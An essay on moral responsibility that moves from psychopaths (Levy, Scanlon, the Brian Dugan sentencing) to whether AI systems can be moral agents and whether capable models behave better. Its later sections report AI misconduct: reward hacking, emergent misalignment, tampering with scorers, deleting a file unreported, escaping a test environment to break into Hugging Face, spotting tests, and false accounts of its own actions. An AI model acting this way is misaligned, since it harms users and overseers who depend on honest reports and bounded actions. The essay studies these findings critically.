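The experiments on moral judgement make it doubtful that most people with high psychopathy scores fail to understand right and wrong. Neil Levy's *Psychopaths and blame* offers an excuse that is meant to apply even if they do understand. Levy thinks blame should depend on an action's *content*, meaning what the agent intends and which relevant facts he is aware of. Treading on someone's foot to hurt them has a different content from treading on it by accident.

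Levy compares the psychopath to an anthropologist who has learned the rules of a foreign community but does not think they bind her. If the community considers it deeply wrong to whistle after dark and she whistles one night, she breaks the rule knowingly, but without the ill will that whistling would express in someone who believed in the rule. Levy also imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who doesn't bother to help catch an escaped slave. His neighbours think he has done wrong, but he has ignored no genuine moral reason and deserves no blame. Levy says that, from the psychopath's point of view, breaking a genuine moral rule is no different.

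Even if a psychopath sees no moral reason not to hurt people, he knows that it matters to his victims. The petrol station robber could see that he was injuring the attendant. An ordinary slave owner who was taught from childhood that slaves' pain doesn't matter also sees no moral reason not to whip them. If blindness to moral reasons excuses the psychopath, it seems to excuse the slave owner too. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, but most people would not.

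Levy's other argument concerns *mental time travel*, the ability to relive your past and imagine your future. He thinks killing a person is worse than killing most animals because a person has plans, which death cuts short. Many psychopaths seem unable to think much beyond the present. One prisoner told interviewers that he was going to be a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he was qualified for none of them. Another said he felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. Levy concludes that such men barely understand what it is to plan a life, so they cannot intend the special harm of wrecking one.

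He admits that this excuse may not cover people with psychopathic traits who plan well. It does not excuse the pension swindler, who has to understand what the widows are saving for in order to defraud them. The excuse depends as much on the robber's poor grasp of time as on his lack of feeling, so it does not show that a cold but patient person is blameless.

Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, identifies a problem for the argument that people who lack certain feelings are not morally responsible. If a psychopath fully understands other people's emotions but does not share them, he should be able to see why they object to what he does, and it seems "too easy to escape being blameworthy" if feeling nothing is enough. If he does not understand their emotions, his lack of understanding might excuse him, rather than his lack of feeling.

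Finlay thought the evidence favoured a failure of understanding. He relied partly on Blair's small study, and larger reviews have since found only a slight deficit in cognitive empathy. If those reviews are right, Finlay's argument implies that most psychopathic offenders are to blame.

### Blaming him

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that we can blame people for failing to see moral reasons. In a passage that Nerantzi quotes, he says that someone who cannot see why my injury should count against his action still "holds that this doesn't count against it". Matthew Talbert develops this idea, arguing that the robber's conduct expresses a commitment to treating the attendant's injuries as irrelevant, and that we blame the robber for that commitment.

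A crocodile also treats your injuries as irrelevant, but unlike the robber, it makes no judgements about what is a reason for what. He could explain why he wanted beer, why he did not want to walk home and why a heavy piece of wood was useful. He could weigh reasons in general, but he gave no weight to injuring the attendant's skull.

The robber knew that he was hurting the attendant, so it is more natural to say that he considered the injury unimportant than that he failed to notice it. Someone who accepts Cleckley's comparison with colour-blindness could object that the robber may have made no judgement about the attendant, just as a man who cannot see red has not judged that tomatoes aren't red. This would be a good objection if the robber hadn't known that he was hurting anyone.

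Heidi Maibom reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She argues that people can come to understand morality deeply without much empathy, and that psychopaths are "bad, not mad". She says that excusing people for being bad would defeat the whole point of the legal system. It would also have the odd result that, if two men committed the same robbery, we would blame the one who felt a twinge of pity and ignored it, but excuse the one who felt none.

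Duff and Kennett could reply that the second man had no choice about feeling nothing, just as a toddler has no choice about being immature. This reply works only if the man is unable to feel, which is hard to establish. Meffert's brain scans suggested that psychopathic offenders respond more normally to other people's pain when someone asks them to empathise. A man who can feel pity but seldom bothers to has a much weaker excuse.

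The two sides also disagree about what blame is. Nerantzi explains that those who excuse psychopaths often follow P. F. Strawson, who connected blame with resentment and indignation. Both are unpleasant to receive, so it seems unfair to direct them at someone who could not have responded to moral reasons. Scanlon's followers treat blame more as a demand that the wrongdoer justify himself. They can ask the robber for a justification, and if his only one is that he wanted a beer, they think he is to blame.

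### What the insanity defence requires

Criminal courts generally side with Maibom. Under the M'Naghten rule, which many English-speaking jurisdictions use in some form, a defendant is insane only if a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. The robber knew both, so the rule would not excuse him. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962 has a broader test, which also excuses people who lack substantial capacity to "appreciate" the wrongfulness of their conduct or to obey the law, as the Department of Justice's *Insanity—Prior Law* explains. Most federal courts used some version of this test until Congress replaced it in 1984.

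However, the Code does not count "an abnormality manifested only by repeated criminal or otherwise anti-social conduct" as a mental disease. This seems to rule out many psychopaths, though a lawyer could argue that shallow emotion is not a form of conduct.

Jefferson and Sifferd (2018) argue in *Are Psychopaths Legally Insane?* that courts should pay less attention to whether psychopathy is a disease and more to what the particular defendant can understand and control. The diagnosis covers very different people. Some are fearless and emotionally flat, while others are anxious and quick to lose their tempers. A high psychopathy score is at most a reason for the court to order further tests.

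Sinnott-Armstrong would excuse more of them. He stresses the word "appreciate", since a person may know that murder is forbidden without appreciating that it is wrong. To test this, he and his colleagues gave prisoners a priming task. When people see a nasty word just before they judge something else, their reaction to the word can affect the judgement before they have time to think. Words for moral wrongs, such as "murder", produced a quick negative response in prisoners with low psychopathy scores. The effect was much weaker or absent in those with high scores, who still reacted normally to unpleasant words unrelated to morality.

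The result would be hard to fake, because the reaction takes less than a second. But this reaction may not be what the law means by appreciation. Sinnott-Armstrong borrowed the method from research on implicit bias, where people who sincerely believe in racial equality often show biased automatic reactions. If their reactions do not prove that they fail to appreciate the wrongness of racism, a prisoner's lack of reaction to "murder" does not prove that he fails to appreciate the wrongness of killing. A pathologist who sees murder victims every week might also stop reacting to the word.

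If these prisoners received an insanity verdict, Sinnott-Armstrong would want them held in secure institutions that concentrate on treatment and management, which could keep some of them locked up longer than a prison sentence would.

Finlay suggests that psychopaths are morally responsible but not criminally responsible. He thinks they have trouble imagining their own future feelings as well as other people's, so the threat of prison does little to deter them. We can judge a psychopath's character harshly, but it may be unjust to punish him for crimes he was bound to commit. However, as Finlay acknowledges, courts punish people for particular crimes, and a man who was bound to commit some crime could still have avoided the one he is on trial for.

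### The sentencing of Brian Dugan

In 2009 a jury in DuPage County, Illinois, had to choose between death and life imprisonment for Brian Dugan. He had abducted, raped and murdered ten-year-old Jeanine Nicarico in 1983, and was already serving life sentences for murdering a woman and a seven-year-old girl. Because he had pleaded guilty, the court did not have to decide whether he was sane. His lawyers argued that his psychopathy was a reason to spare his life.

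Their main witness was Kent Kiehl, a neuroscientist who had scanned the brains of about a thousand prisoners. According to the Daily Herald's *Strange mind of a killer*, he testified that Dugan scored 37 out of 40 on the checklist, among the highest scores he had ever seen. Kiehl said psychopaths make choices, but emotion does not inform those choices the way it informs ours. The prosecutor, Joseph Birkett, accepted that Dugan was an extreme psychopath. "His decision-making was intact," he said. "It may have been evil, but he knew exactly what he was doing."

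Kiehl and Birkett could both have been right about Dugan's mind, since they disagreed mainly about what should follow from it. Pacific Standard's *A Mind of Crime* reports that Kiehl compared executing people like Dugan to telling someone with dyslexia to read Faulkner and then punishing him for failing. But a dyslexic person may be unable to read Faulkner however hard he tries, whereas Dugan only had to leave a child alone. Even if he couldn't do that out of pity, he might have done it to stay out of prison.

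The judge let Kiehl describe his research but not show the jury colour images of brain scans, according to the Daily Herald's *Wired wrong?*. Dugan was scanned 26 years after the murder. Stanford Law School's *Neuroscience and Sentencing* (2009) points out that his way of life and long imprisonment might have changed his brain. Kiehl answered that prisoners' brains look much the same at younger and older ages. If so, Dugan's brain was probably unusual in 1983, but that would not show that he was unable to stop himself.

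After ten hours of deliberation, the jury sentenced Dugan to death. The jurors did not necessarily reject Kiehl's account. As Stanford Law School notes, evidence that makes a man seem less to blame can also make him seem unable to change, so a juror who fully believed Kiehl might have voted for death out of fear. Two years later, Illinois abolished the death penalty, and the governor commuted the sentences of all 15 people on death row to life without parole (Associated Press, 2011).

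Sackris uses Dugan's case to argue that a diagnosis of psychopathy should not affect sentences while the evidence of moral incapacity is so poor. The evidence is too weak for an expert to tell a jury that a man like Dugan cannot make moral judgements. But it may still be reasonable to want more certainty before executing someone than before sparing him.

### Machines as psychopaths

Newspaper headlines sometimes call AI systems psychopaths, and Nerantzi asks what follows if we take the comparison seriously. She begins with Jack Henry Abbott, a convicted criminal and diagnosed psychopath, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". A customer service chatbot that detects anger and replies soothingly seems to be in a similar position.

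Nerantzi thinks psychopaths and machines both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, and are both good at finding means to their ends. The psychopath she has in mind is "subclinical", cold and manipulative but without the chaotic life, and so more like the pension swindler than the impulsive petrol station robber. Her machine is the rational agent of AI textbooks, which picks whatever act best serves the goal it has been given. If its goal is to win at chess and blackmailing the opponent would work, it will use blackmail.

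She concedes that psychopaths and machines differ greatly. Psychopaths are human and conscious, whereas there is not enough evidence to say that any AI system is conscious or can feel pleasure or pain. A psychopath can also choose and reconsider her own goals, while the textbook agent only chooses how to reach its goals. Neither feels guilt, but for different reasons, since the psychopath is able to feel and the machine does not feel anything.

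Nerantzi's comparison somewhat idealises both psychopaths and machines. Much of her evidence about psychopaths comes from prisoners, including Blair's ten patients, rather than from the successful psychopaths she has in mind. Language models also fit the textbook design less neatly than the sales planner does. But her argument requires only that a person and a machine fitting her description could exist.

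Nerantzi compares what people say about psychopaths and machines. Most writers on AI deny that machines are responsible, often because machines cannot empathise with their victims or feel guilty. Yet courts regularly convict callous people. Nerantzi thinks that anyone who excuses machines for lacking moral emotions has a reason to reconsider convicting psychopaths. If those convictions are right, the lack of moral emotions is not enough to exempt machines.

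She does not conclude that machines are therefore responsible, because they may lack something else that responsibility requires. Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor argued in 2020 that some AI systems could meet the criminal law's standards, because subclinical psychopaths meet them. But Lagioia and Sartor saw no benefit in punishing a machine.

### The dilemma

Suppose the pension swindler cannot feel guilt or compassion, and that she and a computer program each write letters to widows. Both predict which lies will work, foresee that the widows will lose their savings, and send the letters because they bring in money. If we blame the swindler because she reasons well and disregards the widows, we seem to have the same grounds for blaming the program. We could excuse the program because it cannot feel for the widows, but that reason seems to excuse her too.

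One could object that the program does not disregard anyone. Scanlon blames people for what they consider unimportant, and it is not obvious that the program considers anything unimportant. Its goal does not mention the widows' losses, but a calculator is not callous just because its programming does not mention them either.

Nerantzi overlooks this option when she sums up the two camps. She says that people who would hold both psychopaths and machines responsible look at outward behaviour and social usefulness rather than inner properties. This describes some legal theorists, but Scanlon and Talbert blame the psychopath for the attitude behind her conduct. They can hold the swindler responsible but not the program, provided they can explain what it takes to have an attitude. Making the program more persuasive would not necessarily bring it closer to having one.

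Many countries already prosecute companies, which gives lawyers another reason to doubt that criminal law requires feelings. A court can convict and fine a company even though the company cannot feel guilty. However, a company acts through directors and employees, who can feel guilty and may run it differently after a fine. Nothing similar happens inside a program when its owner pays a fine.

### Does the capacity to suffer make the difference?

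The swindler can suffer, but the program, as far as anyone knows, cannot. If we base responsibility on this difference, we have to explain why the capacity to suffer matters when guilt and compassion do not. Otherwise we have only chosen a feature because it fits the conclusions we wanted.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz's explanation is that you cannot really understand what it is to hurt someone unless you have felt pain yourself. The swindler has presumably been ill, frightened and short of money at some point, so she knows what she is doing to the widows in a way that the program does not, even though it doesn't bother her. That knowledge would make her responsible even without any moral emotion.

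It is a good explanation, but it does not fit every case. Levy repeats Hare's story of a rapist who knew his victims were frightened but said he did not really understand it, because he had been scared himself and had not found it unpleasant. If he was telling the truth, he had drawn the wrong conclusion about their fear from his own experience. On Véliz's reasoning, he would have at least a partial excuse, and we would be back with the original dilemma.

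It is also unclear how much a person must have felt to be morally responsible. A man who has never been jealous can know that it is cruel to make his friend jealous, because he has heard how miserable jealousy makes people. We would blame him for doing it on purpose. He has been miserable for other reasons, and perhaps someone who had never felt bad in any way could not understand such a description. But that needs an argument, since a machine may have access to far more descriptions of jealousy than he has.

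Other writers say machines cannot be responsible because we cannot punish something that does not suffer. This seems to confuse deserving punishment with being able to receive it. A murderer who falls into a permanent coma before his trial cannot experience a prison sentence, but he is no less guilty. Nerantzi mentions a study that linked psychopathic traits to a higher tolerance for pain, and suggests psychopaths may be somewhat deficient in sentience too. But a boxer may tolerate pain well without being any less conscious. The patients at Oak Ridge also minded confinement enough to take LSD in the hope of getting out.

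### Moral agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define a moral agent without reference to feeling, as an agent whose actions can cause moral good or evil. To be an agent, a system has to interact with its surroundings, change its own state without outside prompting and adapt the rules by which it changes. It does not need a mind, so a program that learned to write fraudulent letters would qualify as a moral agent.

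This is the most permissive of these theories, and the only one on which an intelligent machine would count as a moral agent more or less automatically. The machine would not even need to be very intelligent. But Floridi and Sanders do not say we should blame it. They use "accountable" in a weaker sense than Sinnott-Armstrong does, to mean that the machine is the source of the harm, and they keep "responsible" for agents with intentions and other mental states. We could repair, disconnect or delete the fraudulent program without resenting it. Their view helps us identify what caused the harm, but it gives the program roughly the same status as the vicious dog.

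Kenneth Einar Himma argued in 2009 that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate, and understand and apply moral rules, and that all of these abilities probably require consciousness. He also argued that praising or blaming a machine would be pointless if it could not experience praise or blame. On his view, improving a program that is not conscious brings it no closer to being a moral agent unless the improvement also makes it conscious.

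Véliz reaches a similar conclusion in *Moral Zombies* (2021). In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz thinks an algorithm could at best be a moral zombie. It might avoid harming people as reliably as a kind person does, but it would not know what harm is like and could not care about avoiding it.

In the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) disagrees about consciousness with Véliz, who was one of the thesis's supervisors. Semler imagines an alien, TJ, who arrives on Earth, speaks English and gets on with people. We would want to know whether TJ was a moral agent, and Semler asks whether it would matter if we discovered that TJ's brain was made of gummy worms. Semler defines moral agency by what an agent can do, and argues that a being could have the necessary abilities without any conscious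 experience.

Semler distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A *deontic* moral agent can act wrongly, and a *responsible* moral agent can also be to blame for it. We might say that a six-year-old who pushes her brother down the stairs has done something wrong, but not hold her fully responsible. A machine that was a deontic moral agent but not a responsible one could do wrong without anyone being to blame.

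Semler thinks that existing AI systems are neither, because they have no beliefs or intentions and so do not act in the relevant sense. They also have only a minimal ability to respond to moral reasons, and lack moral understanding. This offers a way out of the dilemma that does not depend on feelings, because the swindler, unlike the program, intends to defraud the widows.

It is hard to say what an intention is. Semler considers a theory on which a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it is the best way to make sense of its behaviour, and argues that language models and game-playing systems fail even this test. But if a system pursued the same plan for weeks and adjusted it sensibly, its behaviour would be harder to explain without attributing beliefs and intentions to it, so greater intelligence could help a machine pass. A stricter theory requires the system to have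 the right kind of internal states, and impressive behaviour is only indirect evidence of them.

Semler would call a machine with intentions responsible only if it also understood moral reasons and responded to them. Even then, Semler thinks it could not fill every role that people fill in a moral community unless it were conscious. A machine without consciousness that defrauded a widow, for instance, could apologise, admit what it had done and repay the money, but it could not feel sorry.

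Semler also argues that it is wrong to hand moral decisions to current systems, even if their answers are reliable. If a parole board let a program determine whether to release the petrol station robber, the program might predict his behaviour better than the board could. But in Semler's view, nobody would have made the decision.

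## Do more capable AI systems behave better?

People already ask AI systems for moral advice and leave them to do jobs unsupervised. Even if Semler is right that today's systems do not really act, we can test whether their advice is good and whether they follow the rules of the job. Good advice is a sign of moral competence, but good conduct is weaker evidence of moral motivation in a machine than in a person, because a machine might behave well without having any motives.

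### Can language models tell right from wrong?

*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, then the most powerful model behind ChatGPT, on five moral wrongs, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Some of these acts were ones that Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl had asked prisoners to sort. GPT-4 and 68 students on a philosophy course explained why each act was or was not wrong. The researchers paired GPT-4's explanations with the best ones from the students and asked 286 American adults to compare them, without mentioning that a computer had written half.

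Over the ten pairs, the average participant agreed with GPT-4 roughly two more times than with the students. Participants also thought the writer of GPT-4's answers was more trustworthy and virtuous, but not more compassionate.

But these were easy cases. GPT-4 had learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which people often condemn armed robbery, so it could have done well by repeating what everyone says, as Cleckley thought his patients did.

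Kilov, Hendy and colleagues object in *Discerning What Matters* that most tests give a model a moral problem with the important facts already picked out. Real problems are seldom like that. A nurse may have to notice, halfway through a dull handover note, that nobody has told a patient about a change in his treatment. The researchers compared six leading models of the time with ordinary people and professional philosophers. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on ready-made problems, but several did worse when the important facts were buried among irrelevant ones. Newer models may have overcome this weakness, but a test can only detect it if the model has to pick out the important facts itself.

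A model can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, so Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that checking whether models agree with people is not enough. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* adds that researchers define moral competence differently in different tests and so reach different conclusions about the same abilities.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) attempts to set a common standard. Its authors include Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, as well as May, who argued that adults can make moral judgements without emotion. They distinguish moral *performance*, producing morally appropriate answers, from moral *competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

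Suppose a hospital asks a model which of two patients should get a kidney, and the model performs well by picking the one who will die sooner without it. To find out whether it chose that patient because of the urgency, we could test whether its answer stays the same when we swap the patients' names and changes when we swap their prognoses. Haas and colleagues call for both kinds of test, some designed to expose a model's mistakes and others to confirm that it responds to the right things. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where May works, they think evidence of competence is likely to be the best guide to whether a model will perform reliably on a large scale.

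This is the same idea as asking a blind man about a fruit he has never come across, but it is harder to apply to a model, because its training text may cover almost every fruit. Testing is also difficult because people all over the world use the same models and disagree about what is right, so the testers have to decide whose answers count as appropriate.

Passing every such test would show only that a model is competent. The prisoners with high psychopathy scores in Young's study could also tell a deliberate poisoner from a friend who made a mistake, and nobody took this as a sign that they cared about the victim.

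### Giving a machine an empathy questionnaire

In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) tried to measure something closer to caring by giving 11 language models tests of cognitive and affective empathy between June and November 2024. The table compares GPT-4o, which did best overall, with people tested by other researchers.

| | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Working out emotions from written situations | 80% | 71% (psychology students) |
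| Recognising emotions from photographs of eyes | 83% | 67% (master's students) |
| Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, out of 64 | 14 | about 45 (psychology students) |

The difference on the photographs was not statistically significant, and GPT-4o recognised fear only half the time, less often than the students did. Three models, including GPT-4o, got perfect marks on a set of stories about white lies and misunderstandings, but the people in that comparison were children aged 12 or under, which makes the result less impressive.

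Still, the more capable models usually did better on the written tests. TinyLlama, a very small model, scored only 24 per cent on the written situations. These questions have right answers, so a high score shows an ability to work out what people feel, unless the model had seen the answers in training.

The third row may not show that GPT-4o understands feelings without sharing them, like the popular picture of a psychopath, because the Toronto questionnaire asks people to rate themselves. Half of its 16 items describe concern for others and half describe indifference, and researchers score the second half in reverse. Someone who answered "never" to every item because he never felt anything should therefore get 32. Five of the models got exactly 0, which an honest model would get only by reporting the greatest possible indifference on all 16 items.

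Five different models are unlikely to have done so. They may have declined to answer, saying they were computer programs, and the researchers may have counted each refusal as zero. Or the researchers may have added up the answers without reversing any. Williams and Rosman acknowledge that self-report is a poor way to measure affective empathy, but they conclude that language models lack genuine emotional experience. That may be true, but a score of 0 or 14 is little evidence for it.

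The main problem, which even perfect scoring would not solve, is that the questionnaire cannot show whether a language model feels anything. A student who writes that other people's troubles upset him may be lying or mistaken, but he is describing something he could have noticed in himself. A language model's answer depends on what its developers trained it to write. They could train one copy to write that it has no feelings and another to write that it is tender-hearted, and the two would get opposite scores whether or not either felt anything. The questionnaire can still show how a model will talk about feelings, which matters to a lonely person who confides in it.

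Looking inside the model may be more useful. A *functional emotion* is an internal state that affects behaviour somewhat as an emotion would, whether or not the system feels anything. In 2026 Anthropic reported finding such states in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers strengthened a pattern associated with desperation, the model became more likely to cheat on a programming task it could not solve.

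An experiment like this doesn't rely on self-report, because the researchers change the state and watch what the model does. To test for something like affective empathy, they could look for a pattern inside the model that appears when a user is in distress, then weaken it and see whether the model treats the user worse. If it did, the model would have something that served the same function as the discomfort Blair thinks a child feels when another child cries. We still wouldn't know whether the model felt discomfort.

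### Capability or training?

More capable models also tend to agree more with human moral intuitions. Myers and Everett cite two studies, one by Kazuhiro Takemoto in 2026 and an earlier one by Takemoto and Muhammad Shahrul Zaim bin Ahmad. The earlier study gave 52 language models dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another, and compared the models' choices with those of people around the world. Among models that anyone can download, larger ones tended to make choices closer to people's. But newer versions of a model did not consistently agree with people more than older versions did.

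Myers and Everett think that training produces most of this agreement. Developers ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. They also write principles for it to follow and hire people to provoke it into misbehaving so that they can correct it. The companies that can afford to build the most capable models can also afford the most training of this kind. On this view, more capable models agree more with human morality only because their developers also pay for more of this training.

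Elinder and Erixson dealt with a similar problem by comparing twin brothers. The equivalent for machines would be to compare two copies of the same model given different moral training.

### One model, two kinds of training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues made such a comparison, though they had set out to study something else. They trained GPT-4o further, or *fine-tuned* it, on 6,000 examples in which a programmer asks for help and gets code with security holes that nobody mentions. When they then asked the model a set of selected questions about other subjects, about 20 per cent of its answers included things like praise for tyrants, dangerous advice, or the opinion that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. They called the effect *emergent misalignment*, because nothing in the examples was about tyrants or slavery.

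Six thousand examples are very few compared with GPT-4o's earlier training data, and the fine-tuned model could still write code and hold a conversation. The change in its answers was far too large for a loss of intelligence to explain. This strongly supports the view that capability alone does not keep a model's behaviour good, as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

Goals and abilities may not always be as separate as they are in the two flood-pump planners. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, many of its other habits changed too. Those wider changes disappeared when they repeated the fine-tuning with the same code but had the user explain that he needed it for a computer security class. In the first version, the model seems to have learned to act like the kind of assistant that would secretly sabotage a customer's program.

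OpenAI researchers later traced much of the effect to an internal pattern that is also active when a model processes the words of morally dubious characters, and found that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect. Heylighen may therefore be right that a model learns its values from human writing, but a little training can push it towards the values of such characters.

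Few companies would deliberately train a model on insecure code, but ordinary training can reward bad habits by accident. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of AI, describes Anthropic's research on *reward hacking*. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score by a method its developers did not intend, such as tampering with the tests that check its code. Anthropic found that models that had learned to do this also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human ratings removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

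Telling the model during training that it was allowed to cheat worked better. This resembles the class on computer security. A pupil who looks up the answers because the teacher has said the test is open-book does not learn to be dishonest. Rogero notes that the method has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works.

This evidence only partly supports Myers and Everett's explanation. It shows that bad training can make a capable model behave badly, but it doesn't rule out that greater capability helps when the training is good. A more capable model may learn more from good moral training, just as a clever pupil may learn more from a good teacher than a dull pupil does.

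### Who cheats?

If capability improves conduct, more capable models should cheat less. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published a test of 20 models working as agents on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

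The table shows some of the results, including those from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
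| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. Models that anyone can download, from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, were among those that cheated most. These results may not mean that capable models are more honest, even though OpenAI and Anthropic also make some of the most capable models in the world.

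But the ranking cannot separate the effects of capability from those of training. A careful company might have two models that cheat in 1 and 3 per cent of runs, and a careless company two that cheat in 40 and 50 per cent, with the more capable model cheating more at each company. If both of the careful company's models are more capable than the careless company's, a chart of all four will still show cheating falling overall as capability rises. Michels's pooled data on intelligence and psychopathy may be misleading in the same way.

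Comparing models from one developer helps a little. Google DeepMind's rates range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so the developer alone does not determine how a model behaves. But Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an older generation and Google's faster, cheaper line, so it probably differs from Gemini 4 Neon in both capability and training.

A more capable model may also cheat less because it can do the tasks properly, not because it is more honest. Rogero describes a study in which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes started cheating when the tasks got harder. If Gray Swan's tasks were easy for GPT-6.2 Astra and hard for Gemini 3.8 Flash, task difficulty explains part of the difference in how much they cheated. A fairer comparison would give each model tasks that it could complete honestly about half the time.

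Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no relationship between how capable AI models are and how much they cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models had to break into simulated computer systems while staying within certain limits. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the five models tested were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training, including training for good behaviour, strongly affect how much it cheats.

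That conclusion is plausible, but AISI's five models are a very small sample, and all of them were highly capable. Like the university students in the economists' games, they may have been too similar in ability for a link to appear among them, even if one exists across Gray Swan's 20 models.

Other results conflict. Rogero lists two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's models in one study and Anthropic's in the other. A third study found that more capable models cheated less. We would expect the exceptions for OpenAI and Anthropic if developers' training methods matter more than capability, because capability alone should not affect cheating differently at different companies.

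How much damage AI systems do when they cheat matters as well as how often they cheat. Early systems cheated by accident, like the game-playing programs that went in circles to earn points. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. A weaker model could not have done this, however badly its developers had trained it. If a new model cheats half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as great.

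### Knowing the rule and breaking it

AISI's transcripts also contain something close to competence without motivation. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. In a 2025 test by the evaluation organisation METR, which Rogero describes, a model cheated in 80 per cent of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" to the instructions made no difference.

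The pension swindler also knows the rules she breaks, but the comparison is not exact. The models often wrote nothing about whether they were cheating. When AISI questioned them afterwards, they did not reliably admit what they had done, and they called it wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they seem to have misunderstood what the rules allowed, which is a failure of competence rather than motivation. If a model's account of its recent actions is this unreliable, its answers to a questionnaire about its feelings deserve even less trust.

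Good behaviour in a test can mislead too. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking and then looked for the answers online. A model that can recognise a test might also behave better during it than afterwards, as a prisoner hoping for parole might. The cheating rate of 0.8 per cent shows that GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheated in Gray Swan's scenarios, but it is somewhat weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

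But low-stakes cheating is worth taking seriously. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the concern that such a model will behave worse when more is at stake. Anthropic's research on reward hacking gives this some support, because the models in that research went from faking test results to sabotaging research.

### What people expect of an intelligent machine

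Armstrong asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. The question is meant to sound absurd, but most people seem to expect machines to become more moral as they become more capable. In nine preregistered studies with 3,895 British participants, Myers and Everett asked whether people who are told that a machine is intelligent infer that it is also moral.

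In Study 2b, 362 people read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Both started with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent, OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning and Tom through a pill. The researchers explained that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those might be. Participants rated how well the character understood right and wrong, and how much it cared about fairness, helping others and avoiding harm, both before and after this change.

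Ratings of moral competence rose by about two and a half points on a seven-point scale for both the AI and the man, Tom. That expectation is reasonable, since predicting that an act will hurt someone takes some intelligence. But ratings of moral motivation rose too, by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom. If the changes in ratings follow a bell curve, about 86 per cent of those who read about the AI thought it would care more about others after the breakthrough, and about 71 per cent of those who read about Tom thought he would.

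The larger effect for AI is surprising, because there is more reason to expect intelligence and kindness to go together in people, who depend on one another's cooperation. Myers and Everett suggest that people think morality comes naturally to humans, whereas a machine would have to work it out. Participants may also have thought an unintelligent AI cared about very little, which left its rating more room to rise. When the researchers asked directly in Study 3 how much the breakthrough would change the AI and the man, the effect on moral motivation was almost the same for the AI (0.92) and the man (0.89).

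Part of the result also has a simpler explanation. If a researcher asks you how moral someone is, tells you one new fact about him and asks again, you may assume that the fact is supposed to matter. But this cannot explain the whole result, because the pattern also appeared in studies where each person read only one description and gave one set of ratings.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a related habit that it calls *linguistic pareidolia*. Just as people see faces in clouds, they see a mind behind fluent sentences, even when the sentences are not good evidence of one. This habit might make the inference stronger with a real chatbot than with OmegaAI, which participants only read about.

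In Study 2b, participants trusted the AI much more after the breakthrough, but its danger rating fell by only 0.17 standard deviations, which may not be a real change. Tom's danger rating rose. In Study 3, people expected the breakthrough to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. These answers are compatible, because you might trust a brilliant surgeon more than a mediocre one and still think she could do more harm if she wanted to.

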